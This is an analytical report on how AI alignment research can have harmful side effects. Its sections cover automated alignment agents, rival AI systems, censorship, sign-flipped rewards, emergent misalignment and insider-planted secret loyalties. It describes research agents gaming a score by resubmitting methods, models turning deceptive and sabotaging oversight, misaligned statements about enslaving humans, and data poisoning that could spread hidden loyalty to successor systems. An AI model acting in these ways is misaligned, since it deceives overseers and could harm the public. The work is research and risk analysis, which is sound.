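A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* adds that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique works. Authors have an incentive to present their methods favorably, and most new architectures don't last. H3 has lasted longer than most, since later state space models such as Mamba built on its design. It is therefore a better candidate for a case of safety research speeding up capabilities than the early comments suggested, but its influence does not come close to showing that research on induction heads improved a frontier model.

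Another commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thinks interpretability has led to as few improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and that far more papers use it to advance capabilities than alignment. He could name only one new alignment method, which steers a model by adding to its internal activity. The capabilities papers all seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on the circuits inside transformers.

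If he is right, "no measurable gain at the frontier" doesn't settle whether the balance between safety and capabilities has improved. His count of papers is informal, though, and weights an unsuccessful architecture as heavily as a useful one. The comparison also leaves out that an interpretability finding can improve safety by helping people detect a problem, even if it doesn't provide a new way to train a model. So far the evidence supports a small effect on capabilities, and H3 is the main reason not to call it zero.

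### Automated alignment researchers

In the earlier cases, other people adopted a finished technique. With automated safety research, the main concern is the agent that produces the techniques, because an agent that can make a model more honest might also be able to make it better at mathematics.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early version from April, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem where a weak model has to teach a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score is the strong model's improvement over its teacher, divided by the largest improvement it could have made. If the teacher scores 50 and the student could reach 90 with ideal training, a result of 0.23 means the student scored about 59, and 0.97 means it scored about 89.

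Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, which cost about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

This score is close to a capability measure. A method that gets strong performance from poor supervision would help anyone training models on tasks with few reliable answers. The Sonnet 4 result suggests that these methods didn't give Anthropic a more capable product, but it was a single trial.

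In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a more ambitious study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small models, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to hidden instructions. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. It then saw how other agents' methods had done and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

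For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' reported method was the best of about 150.

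The study checked capabilities only for losses. It rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but would have passed one that made the model better at them. That makes sense for a company that doesn't want safety training to spoil its product, but Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend checking for gains as well. Chen and colleagues add that a method may have affected other capabilities that they didn't measure.

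The larger spillover could come from the agents' working environment, which the team has made public. Its main parts are the survey of earlier research, a forum for sharing results, a ranking of methods and a separate program that scores them. Little of this is specific to alignment, so someone could replace the safety tests with coding or mathematics tests and use the rest with few changes. The team also tested the system with parts removed. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%, and without the literature survey, 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a team that automates capabilities research would find such results useful.

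Methods for detecting cheating would also be useful to that team. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which would waste just as much computing power in capabilities research.

Automation may also suit capabilities research better than alignment research. Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. Chen and colleagues expect that capabilities may improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to obtain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents may produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and that developers may then wrongly believe their next system is safe. Mistakes in capabilities research are more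 likely to show up as worse scores.

However, the agents probably owe most of their skill to Claude, which Anthropic built as a general-purpose model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from a human researcher, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The surrounding tools helped, but they are fairly simple, and AI companies have strong reasons to build their own. Anthropic says that frontier models already help develop their successors. So the public code probably adds little at the largest companies and more for smaller teams that haven't built such a system.

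This research could also speed up AI development commercially, by a route like the one for RLHF. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, while the released model closed 72%. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If the result holds beyond the ten failures tested, companies could get new models to behave acceptably much sooner, which would help safety but also remove one cause of release delays.

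### Evidence that would settle the matter

Most of the evidence on RLHF comes from people who helped develop it or had already argued against it. AI companies could replace much of the guesswork with data. OpenAI could train the same underlying model in two ways, one with RLHF and one with examples only, and give each version to similar groups of users for a few months. The difference in how many people keep using and paying for each version would show how much commercial value RLHF adds. To work out how much RLHF sped up AI capabilities, researchers would also need to know when rival companies began their own work on RLHF and whether ChatGPT's success led them to. Minutes of investment decisions from late 2022 and early 2023 would help to show how much spending that success brought forward.

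The most useful evidence on process supervision would be an account from OpenAI of how it trained o1. Without that, another laboratory could train two otherwise identical reasoning models on the same computing budget, one with rewards for individual steps and one without. If the step rewards made little difference, the safety work probably contributed little to later models.

Citation studies would be less useful on their own. Authors often cite work that influenced them only slightly, and companies may not publish the methods they rely on most. For interpretability, it would be better to start with recent frontier models and trace their main design changes backwards. Engineers could say where each idea came from and what they would have tried next without it. They might answer more honestly in an anonymous survey than a company would in a statement, although people do not always remember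 where they got an idea.

Automated safety research is the easiest case to test because the code is public and the work is still early. A trusted evaluator could give the agents from the August study a set of capability benchmarks and compare their progress with that of the same model in a basic research program with no forum or shared survey. If both made similar progress, most of the result would come from the underlying model rather than the safety team's tools. If the safety team's version did much better, that would be direct evidence that its safety work can also advance capabilities. The evaluator should use small models and keep any new training methods private, since a successful test would itself produce capabilities research.

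## Misuse that gives AI systems conflicting aims

An alignment method that works as intended can still do harm if rivals all use it. Hou and Green worry that bad actors might "sow conflicting alignments", but *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* also describes how conflict could arise without malice. One country could build an AGI that fits its own values but clashes with another country's. The AGI might then cause significant harm, or its builders might have to confine it to their own country.

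### From a working method to rival systems

Suppose a research team publishes a method that reliably gives a model whatever aims its developer chooses. States, companies and armed groups adopt it, and each gives its systems its own aims. Because the systems reliably pursue those aims, their owners trust them to negotiate, trade, manage supplies and advise commanders. Eventually, two of these systems compete for the same resource, each on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Both systems are working as intended, but they pursue their principals' rivalry faster than people could and with less supervision.

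An adversary could also give other people's systems conflicting aims. If AI agents from several companies jointly run a power grid, someone who can retrain one agent could give it an aim that makes cooperation with the others impossible.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report a small experiment that resembles the first steps of this scenario. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to leave a clear path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

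Each copy followed its training, but both had the same goal of letting the vehicle through. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and they expect it to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict between systems with different goals, which more capable AI could make worse.

### How conflict could become catastrophic

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome for which some alternative would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. War usually qualifies, because the two sides could have agreed on a similar settlement without the destruction. Two intelligent negotiators may still fail to reach such a deal if each has private information.

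In an invented example, AI negotiators for two states are dividing a gas field worth 100. If they fail to agree, the states fight and destroy 20 of that value. The first negotiator thinks there is a 70% chance that the other state is weak and would settle for 20. Otherwise the other state is strong and would rather fight than take less than 50. Fighting a strong state would leave the first state with 30.

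If the first negotiator demands 50, it gets 50 for certain. If it demands 80, it gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 on average. A loyal negotiator therefore demands 80 and accepts a 30% chance of war. If war breaks out, the states end up with 30 and 50, though a split of 40 and 60 would have been better for both. The strong state can't prevent war by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same announcement.

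Better alignment doesn't solve this, since the gamble is in the first state's interest. Greater intelligence may not solve it either. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the parties' incentives, not a lack of ability.

States can try to avoid failed bargains by making credible commitments, but the same ability makes their threats more effective. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. A threat like this is most convincing when nobody can call it off, so states have a reason to take people out of the decision. If two states make incompatible commitments this way, neither can back down. Alignment research could add to this danger, because a threat delegated to an AI is credible only if others expect the AI to carry it out.

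Speed leaves less time to correct mistakes. In May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. An exchange can halt trading, but nobody can halt two armies in the same way. A state that waits for human approval may also lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to delegate more and test less.

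Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from neutral starting conditions. In another 2024 study, 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced ones avoided collapse only 54% of the time.

These models are now old, and simulated nations are a poor guide to real governments. The studies also gave ordinary models rival roles instead of training them to hold rival values. The results suggest that AI systems can come into conflict without any new alignment method, so it is unclear how much a better method would add to the risk.

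### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

An AI that obeys its operator is less likely to pursue its own aims, but more useful to a malicious operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this trade-off for AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. They think a misaligned AGI might take control from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. With an aligned AGI, the people in charge of it could take control instead, which would be much harder with an AI that didn't reliably carry out their plans. If several people had access to aligned AGIs, any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

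Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment", because it depends partly on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with one group may ignore everyone else, but nobody is left out if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally.

The risk of misuse also depends on whether the AI's goals change with its principal's. Under static alignment, the AI's goals match its principal's current goals, but the two may later diverge. Under dynamic alignment, the AI keeps up with its principal's changing goals. Dynamic alignment carries more misuse risk because a malicious principal can direct the AI through a long and changing plan. Static alignment limits this risk but brings back the risk of misalignment.

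The argument also applies to techniques already in use, because they work for many goals. Companies use RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, partly to make models refuse dangerous requests. But a developer can use the same methods to replace those refusals with other behaviour. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anyone who has a model's weights could use representation engineering for the same purpose.

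Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques. They think robustness research may largely avoid the trade-off, since it makes a model's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour should be. This is persuasive when the malicious person is a user trying to get round the model's safeguards, but much less so when it is the developer, because robustness also makes the developer's rules harder to get round.

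They want researchers to keep working on alignment, but propose that technical alignment papers routinely include a short dual-use assessment of whether the technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. This would make up for the x-risk sheet's lack of follow-up boxes on misuse. They also want safety evaluations to cover misuse by developers and people who steal a model, as well as users.

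### The censor's toolkit

Censorship is a form of misuse that is already happening. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They sort the tools into three groups by the stage at which a developer applies them:

| Method | What a censor needs | Effect on the model | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the training process and very large amounts of computing power | Fundamental, since the model never learns the material | Chinese companies remove material that matches lists of forbidden keywords |
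| Training on preferences or guidelines | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Lasting, though further training can undo it | China's internet regulator requires a set of 5,000–10,000 prompts that a model must refuse |
| Hidden instructions and output filters | Access to the running system and little computing power | Superficial but quick to change | Elon Musk's Grok shifted towards his political views, apparently after changes to its instructions |

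Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". About half of the prompts that Chinese models must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

After Grok received new instructions to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler. Such instructions are a crude way to steer a model, and better alignment methods would help an owner push a political agenda without such embarrassing side effects.

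Ball and Hackemann take these cases from press reports and earlier studies. The cases are good evidence that companies and governments use such tools for political ends, but weaker evidence that they needed alignment research to do so. Censors used keyword lists and filters long before anyone aligned a language model. Governments can also ban foreign models, an objection the paper discusses. The argument against alignment research is strongest for preference and guideline training, which safety researchers helped to develop. With written guidelines, a company can change a model's politics without collecting a new set of human ratings.

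Ball and Hackemann still want the research to continue. They cite reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and argue that criminals and terrorists would find models without safeguards more useful. They also expect misalignment to do more damage as AI acts with less supervision. They recommend independent audits, competition between many models, and tests that can reveal suppressed information without the developer's help.

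They also describe an opposing view that alignment research should stop. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) are a safeguard for people living under censorship. Researchers who work on preventing jailbreaks rarely have to consider that their work could weaken this safeguard, and a dual-use assessment would prompt them to do so.

### Whether models already carry their makers' values

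Alignment methods do not yet seem to have given Chinese models their makers' national values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys, one on moral judgements and one on wider social values, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese or telling them to answer as a Chinese person reduced the American skew only slightly.

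Models also show similarities on tests of political opinion. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the French model Mistral Large, took a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five were on the economic left in every language, although their exact positions varied. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a larger study in which 96.3% of models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the same kind of test. But it also cites two studies that found Chinese models more favourable to centralised government and Western models more favourable to liberal democracy.

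*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT differ in their politics and geopolitical sympathies, and attributed the differences to training data. If that is right, alignment methods are not the main cause. However, *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research by Bladon and Bent that found a significant part of geopolitical bias comes from post-training, the stage at which developers apply most alignment methods. The language of the prompt then makes the bias stronger.

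Governments can also influence models they don't control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and compared them with the web data that language models learn from. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, so not all of this material is propaganda.

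The sources that AI systems cite are another route. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) analysed 2,961 citations to domestic news outlets in 16 countries, in response to prompts in each country's national language. The AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. This was because they cited commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share of traffic, while they cited state-controlled outlets roughly in proportion to theirs (1.01 times). State-controlled media received 16.7% of citations when the prompts were in the national language and 6.0% when they were in English.

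These findings are consistent if developers add rules on particular topics to models with similar general values. A Chinese model can refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still answer a survey on fairness like an American. Language effects are also distinct from conflicting alignments, since a single model may favour one government's sources in Russian but not in English. None of this shows that rival developers have already built systems with thoroughly opposed values.

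### When different values lead to conflict

The surveys of AI systems' values are less reassuring than they seem, because systems with the same values can still come into conflict when they work for rivals. For example, two AI negotiators may both value fairness and honesty but serve states that want the same gas field. The danger depends on whom a system works for, which no values survey measures.

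Conversely, systems with different values may cooperate well. One company may care most about speed and another about price, which gives them something to trade. Hammond and colleagues think that situations where one side can gain only if the other loses are fairly rare. They add that AI could help settle disputes by finding compromises people had missed, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator.

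Pluralism is harder to judge because it protects against centralized control but also allows AI systems to have conflicting aims. When several models compete, it is harder for a single company or government to control what people read, and a user who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another. Different models are also less likely to all fail in the same way at once. But switching doesn't help a civilian caught between two armies whose AI advisers serve different governments. Pluralism is therefore a better safeguard for sources of information than for systems that control weapons or scarce resources.

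Cooperation research tries to help agents with different goals reach good agreements. In the gas field example, if the strong state could credibly prove its strength, there would be no reason for the gamble. AI systems may be better placed to offer such proof because one system could, in principle, inspect another's code or verify that it has deleted a secret. Agents built on the same model might also cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. If so, the similarity of today's models would be useful.

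Much of this work is still theoretical. When Hammond and colleagues wrote their report in early 2025, methods by which agents learn to encourage each other to cooperate had been used in simple games but not with language models. Tools for making commitments can also support extortion, so cooperation research needs its own dual-use assessment. If the principals are determined to harm each other, even agents that negotiate well can do less to help.

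### What to ask of a particular method

A reviewer should first check whether the method would work equally well for the opposite aim. If the paper trains a model to follow a set of written principles, the authors could instead try harmless principles that oppose each other, such as always favouring trains over planes and then always favouring planes over trains. If the method worked equally well for both, that would suggest anyone could use it for their own aims. A method that only makes agents less vengeful, or better at recognising a fair offer, is less useful to an aggressor, although the aggressor might gain if only its opponents adopted it.

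The reviewer should also ask who could use the technique and who could undo the change. A technique that needs the full training process is mainly useful to large developers and governments, while almost anyone can use one that works through an ordinary prompt. If only the developer can undo the change, the method may protect the model from malicious users while giving the developer more power over everyone else.

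The authors can also test for conflict directly by using their method to train two copies of a model for rival principals and having the copies bargain repeatedly over a shared resource. A second pair, without the special training, would be assigned the same roles only through instructions. If the specially trained pair reached agreement less often or made more threats than the second pair, the method would have added to the risk in that setting. The authors should repeat the test with humans approving each offer, since the loss of supervision is part of the danger.

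A paper on a new form of constitutional AI might usefully answer item 10 by saying that a government with access to a model's weights could use the method to make military agents follow its orders more reliably. The paper would then report how much more reliable the method is than ordinary fine-tuning, and whether agents trained for opposing sides reached fewer agreements. Hou and Green's reply that AI is already heading towards such conflicts might lower the estimate of what the paper adds, but the paper would still need those results.

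## Misuse or error that gives AI one severely harmful aim

A single AI system with a bad enough aim could do enormous damage even without a rival to fight. Hou and Green mention this possibility only briefly, but other writers have worked out how it might happen. Some of them argue that better control over an AI's aims could make the worst outcomes worse.

The usual example of an AI with the wrong aim is one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone for their raw materials, but it would gain nothing from keeping people alive and in pain. A system has to represent what people value before it can aim at what they most fear. If someone reversed the aim of a system that did represent those values, by accident or on purpose, the result could be worse than extinction.

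### A reversed sign

Researchers at OpenAI once reversed a model's aim by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes using RLHF to make a language model continue a text in a positive tone. In simplified form, training maximised *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the rating people would give the text, *d* is how far the text strays from the original model's language, and *β* sets how strongly training penalises straying.

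A code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the text's rating and *βd* is a penalty for strange language. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training maximised −*r* − *βd*, which favoured the worst-rated text that still read like normal English. Reversing the whole formula would have given −*r* + *βd*, which favours both bad ratings and strange language and usually produces gibberish. The raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text severely, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a training run.

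Smaller reversals, where individual preferences in human feedback are recorded the wrong way round, are "ubiquitous" according to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method that copes with them. Scattered errors like these probably make training less accurate without reversing the AI's aim.

The online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is about whether a bug like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. One participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI learning from scratch with a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In this person's experience, such systems usually fail to learn anything, and developers can switch them off long before they are able to deceive anyone. Another participant initially estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about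 1 in 30,000. This person pointed out that the bug had already happened once at a major company, and that future developers might be negligent or unlucky.

The first participant made an exception for a system that already knows a great deal about the world when its developers give it a goal. This is closer to current practice, since companies train a model on huge amounts of text before they align it, which also explains why OpenAI's faulty model wrote fluently. But no company gives its model a complete formula for human values, and a model that behaved atrociously in every conversation would be hard to overlook. A total reversal therefore seems very unlikely to reach the public. An error that affected only one part of the objective, or occurred after release, would be harder to catch.

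### When nearly right is worse than wrong

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls an AI with almost human values a "near miss". In the extreme case, which he hopes is unrealistic, the AI has a perfect copy of human values with the sign reversed. In his milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets the idea of a happy mind slightly wrong and creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. These creatures would suffer much less than the victims of a reversed AI, because their suffering would be a side effect and not the goal.

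Tomasik gives an everyday example of a small error reversing a message's meaning. In 2016, a worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a hackers' email "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Gibberish would have done no harm, but an answer wrong by two letters helped the hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

He also roughly calculates when it is dangerous to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can at best remove that millionth, while one with the aim reversed would create all the suffering that is possible. Teaching the aim then does more harm than good on average if the chance of reversal is above one in a million. The 1 in 30,000 chance from the online discussion would be more than 30 times that threshold.

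The result depends on both the made-up millionth and the goal. If happiness would otherwise be rare, someone who wants to create it has much more to gain from success than to lose from a reversal. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does harm.

Tomasik describes how the risk of a near miss changes as alignment research as a whole progresses. With no research, the risk is close to zero because an AI won't be aimed anywhere near human values. The risk then rises to a peak and falls back to zero with perfect research. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on now, so a reviewer has reason to worry about an alignment method that works fairly well. But this curve leaves out every other risk, and Tomasik doubts that near misses would cause more suffering overall than an AI with no interest in human values. A paperclip maximiser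 might simulate people in agony if that helped it make paperclips, whereas a nearly aligned AI might at least avoid the worst torments.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering on a cosmic scale is about as probable as extinction. Their estimate covers every cause of such suffering, so it isn't evidence that a reversed sign in an AI's objective is any more likely.

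### Keeping a distance from the worst outcomes

Engineers can look for sign errors one at a time, or they can try to design an AI in which no single error would be so terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed the second approach in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He uses "hyperexistential" for a fate worse than a quick death for everyone, and argues that a design for AGI should be far away from any design that would bring about such a fate. An AGI that contains a complete description of human values breaks this principle, because one sign error could make it pursue the opposite of those values.

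One obvious patch is to add a decoy to the AI's values, an invented event ranked as the worst thing that could happen, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular code on it. A reversed AI would then cover the universe in these pieces of paper. But the AI might reason about its own design and conclude that nobody would ever make the papers unless its values mentioned them. The easiest way to prevent them would then be to leave the decoy out of its successor, which would remove the protection. A possible repair is to choose an event that is bound to happen occasionally anyway, and give it so little weight that the AI spends hardly any effort preventing it.

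Yudkowsky prefers to keep the dangerous information, the full range of human values, out of an early AGI. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. People who label outcomes for it would put death and everything worse than death in one category, "bad". If the sign of its objective flipped, so that it sought bad outcomes, it would have no way to pick out the ones worse than death.

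He doesn't think designers can keep AI as far from ordinary extinction as from fates worse than death, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is powerful enough to destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so they should be easier to avoid. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) makes a similar case for working on the worst outcomes, since avoiding some outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one.

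Reviewers can apply the principle by checking whether a method teaches an AI a detailed model of what people love and hate. Such a method moves the AI closer to the danger, while one that makes it better at staying within a task does not. The principle fits language models badly, though, because they learn from novels, news and history and so have plenty of information about what people find horrifying before alignment begins.

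### Emergent misalignment

Experiments show that a small change to a language model can bring out some of this material. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the journal version (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of one set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When the researchers asked for its philosophical views, it produced statements such as "humans should be enslaved by AI".

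In one control, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This prevented the broad misalignment, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The misalignment seems to depend on the assistant giving harmful code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to the same kinds of question. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

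More realistic training had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. A developer could therefore produce part of the effect by accident, though probably not all of it. The effect is not severe so far, because these models are chatbots that give malicious answers, and nobody has shown that they would carry out a long harmful plan.

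### What causes it, and what reverses it

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

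Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its first training data, including villains. The quickest way for it to get better at giving bad advice is to play a character who would give it, and that character also behaves badly in other ways. Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

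The account is still incomplete. Misalignment varies a lot from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before the harmful training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews studies that found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

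The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, although this model was still more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour didn't fully return to its original level.

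Prevention during training is harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to penalise the harmful features. The penalty stopped working by the second pass through the data because the model learned to represent the same trait in another way. Completely blocking the relevant directions still worked after a second pass.

### What publication gives attackers and defenders

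Researchers have published many deliberately misaligned models, but the models themselves are poor tools for a criminal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Someone who wants dangerous instructions is therefore better off with an obedient model.

The knowledge is more useful to an attacker than the models are. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious people could misalign a model by tampering with its training data, and that the altered data might look innocent enough to pass a developer's filters. Before 2025, a developer might have worried about bad code in a coding model's training data only because it led the model to write more bad code.

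That warning helps defenders at least as much, since they have to decide which data to check. They also get a way to detect the problem early. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the usual tests still showed no misalignment. The first paper on the effect may have given attackers a new idea, but developers also learned from it about a fault they could have caused themselves. A later paper that offered a more efficient way to produce the effect would be harder to justify, unless it also improved detection or repair.

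### Steering by insiders

An outside attacker has to get past a company's defences, but an employee may not have to. Misuse is one side of the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, and for insiders it could mean taking power covertly or manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders.

Tom Davidson and two co-authors developed the argument in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. One of their main concerns is secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve its users and obey the law but really advances the interests of a few people, such as a company's chief executive. If companies use AI to build its successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them, and the systems that a government later installs in its army might all share it. The plotters of earlier coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could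 refuse, but machines that took over those jobs might comply.

No one has publicly shown a deployed AI with a secret loyalty of this kind, but at least one insider has changed a public chatbot without permission. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and published the instructions.

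The change was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once. The incident shows that one person could alter what a widely used model said, but it is little evidence of how long a careful change would last. A loyalty built into the model's weights that affected its behavior only in rare situations wouldn't appear in published instructions and might never come up in testing.

Interpretability might help to find such an aim. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the 100 features whose activity increased most after the harmful training, even when they didn't use the questions designed to reveal misalignment. But they had a copy of the model from before that training and knew what kind of problem they were looking for, and an outside auditor may have neither advantage.

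Secret loyalty is probably the most serious of these dangers, because the people behind it would be trying to make it work and keep it hidden. How much a safety paper adds to the danger depends on its topic. For example, a method that makes a model's values more stable under later training would also make a hidden loyalty harder to remove. Researchers who propose such a method should report whether auditors can still detect and undo a bad value that was trained into a model using it.

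### Learning misalignment from texts about it

A safety paper could also do harm just by being in an AI's training data. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many stories and research papers about AI systems that lie to people or resist being switched off. If a model learns from these how an AI is expected to behave, warnings about misalignment might help cause it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

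Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. Two more had the ordinary data plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in dangerous situations. The AI systems chose the bad option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's.

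They then tested each model on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations from the first group of questions in the table, but not the second.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
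|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make these models worse. The extra negative documents had a small effect that didn't carry over to new situations, while positive documents had a far larger effect that did.

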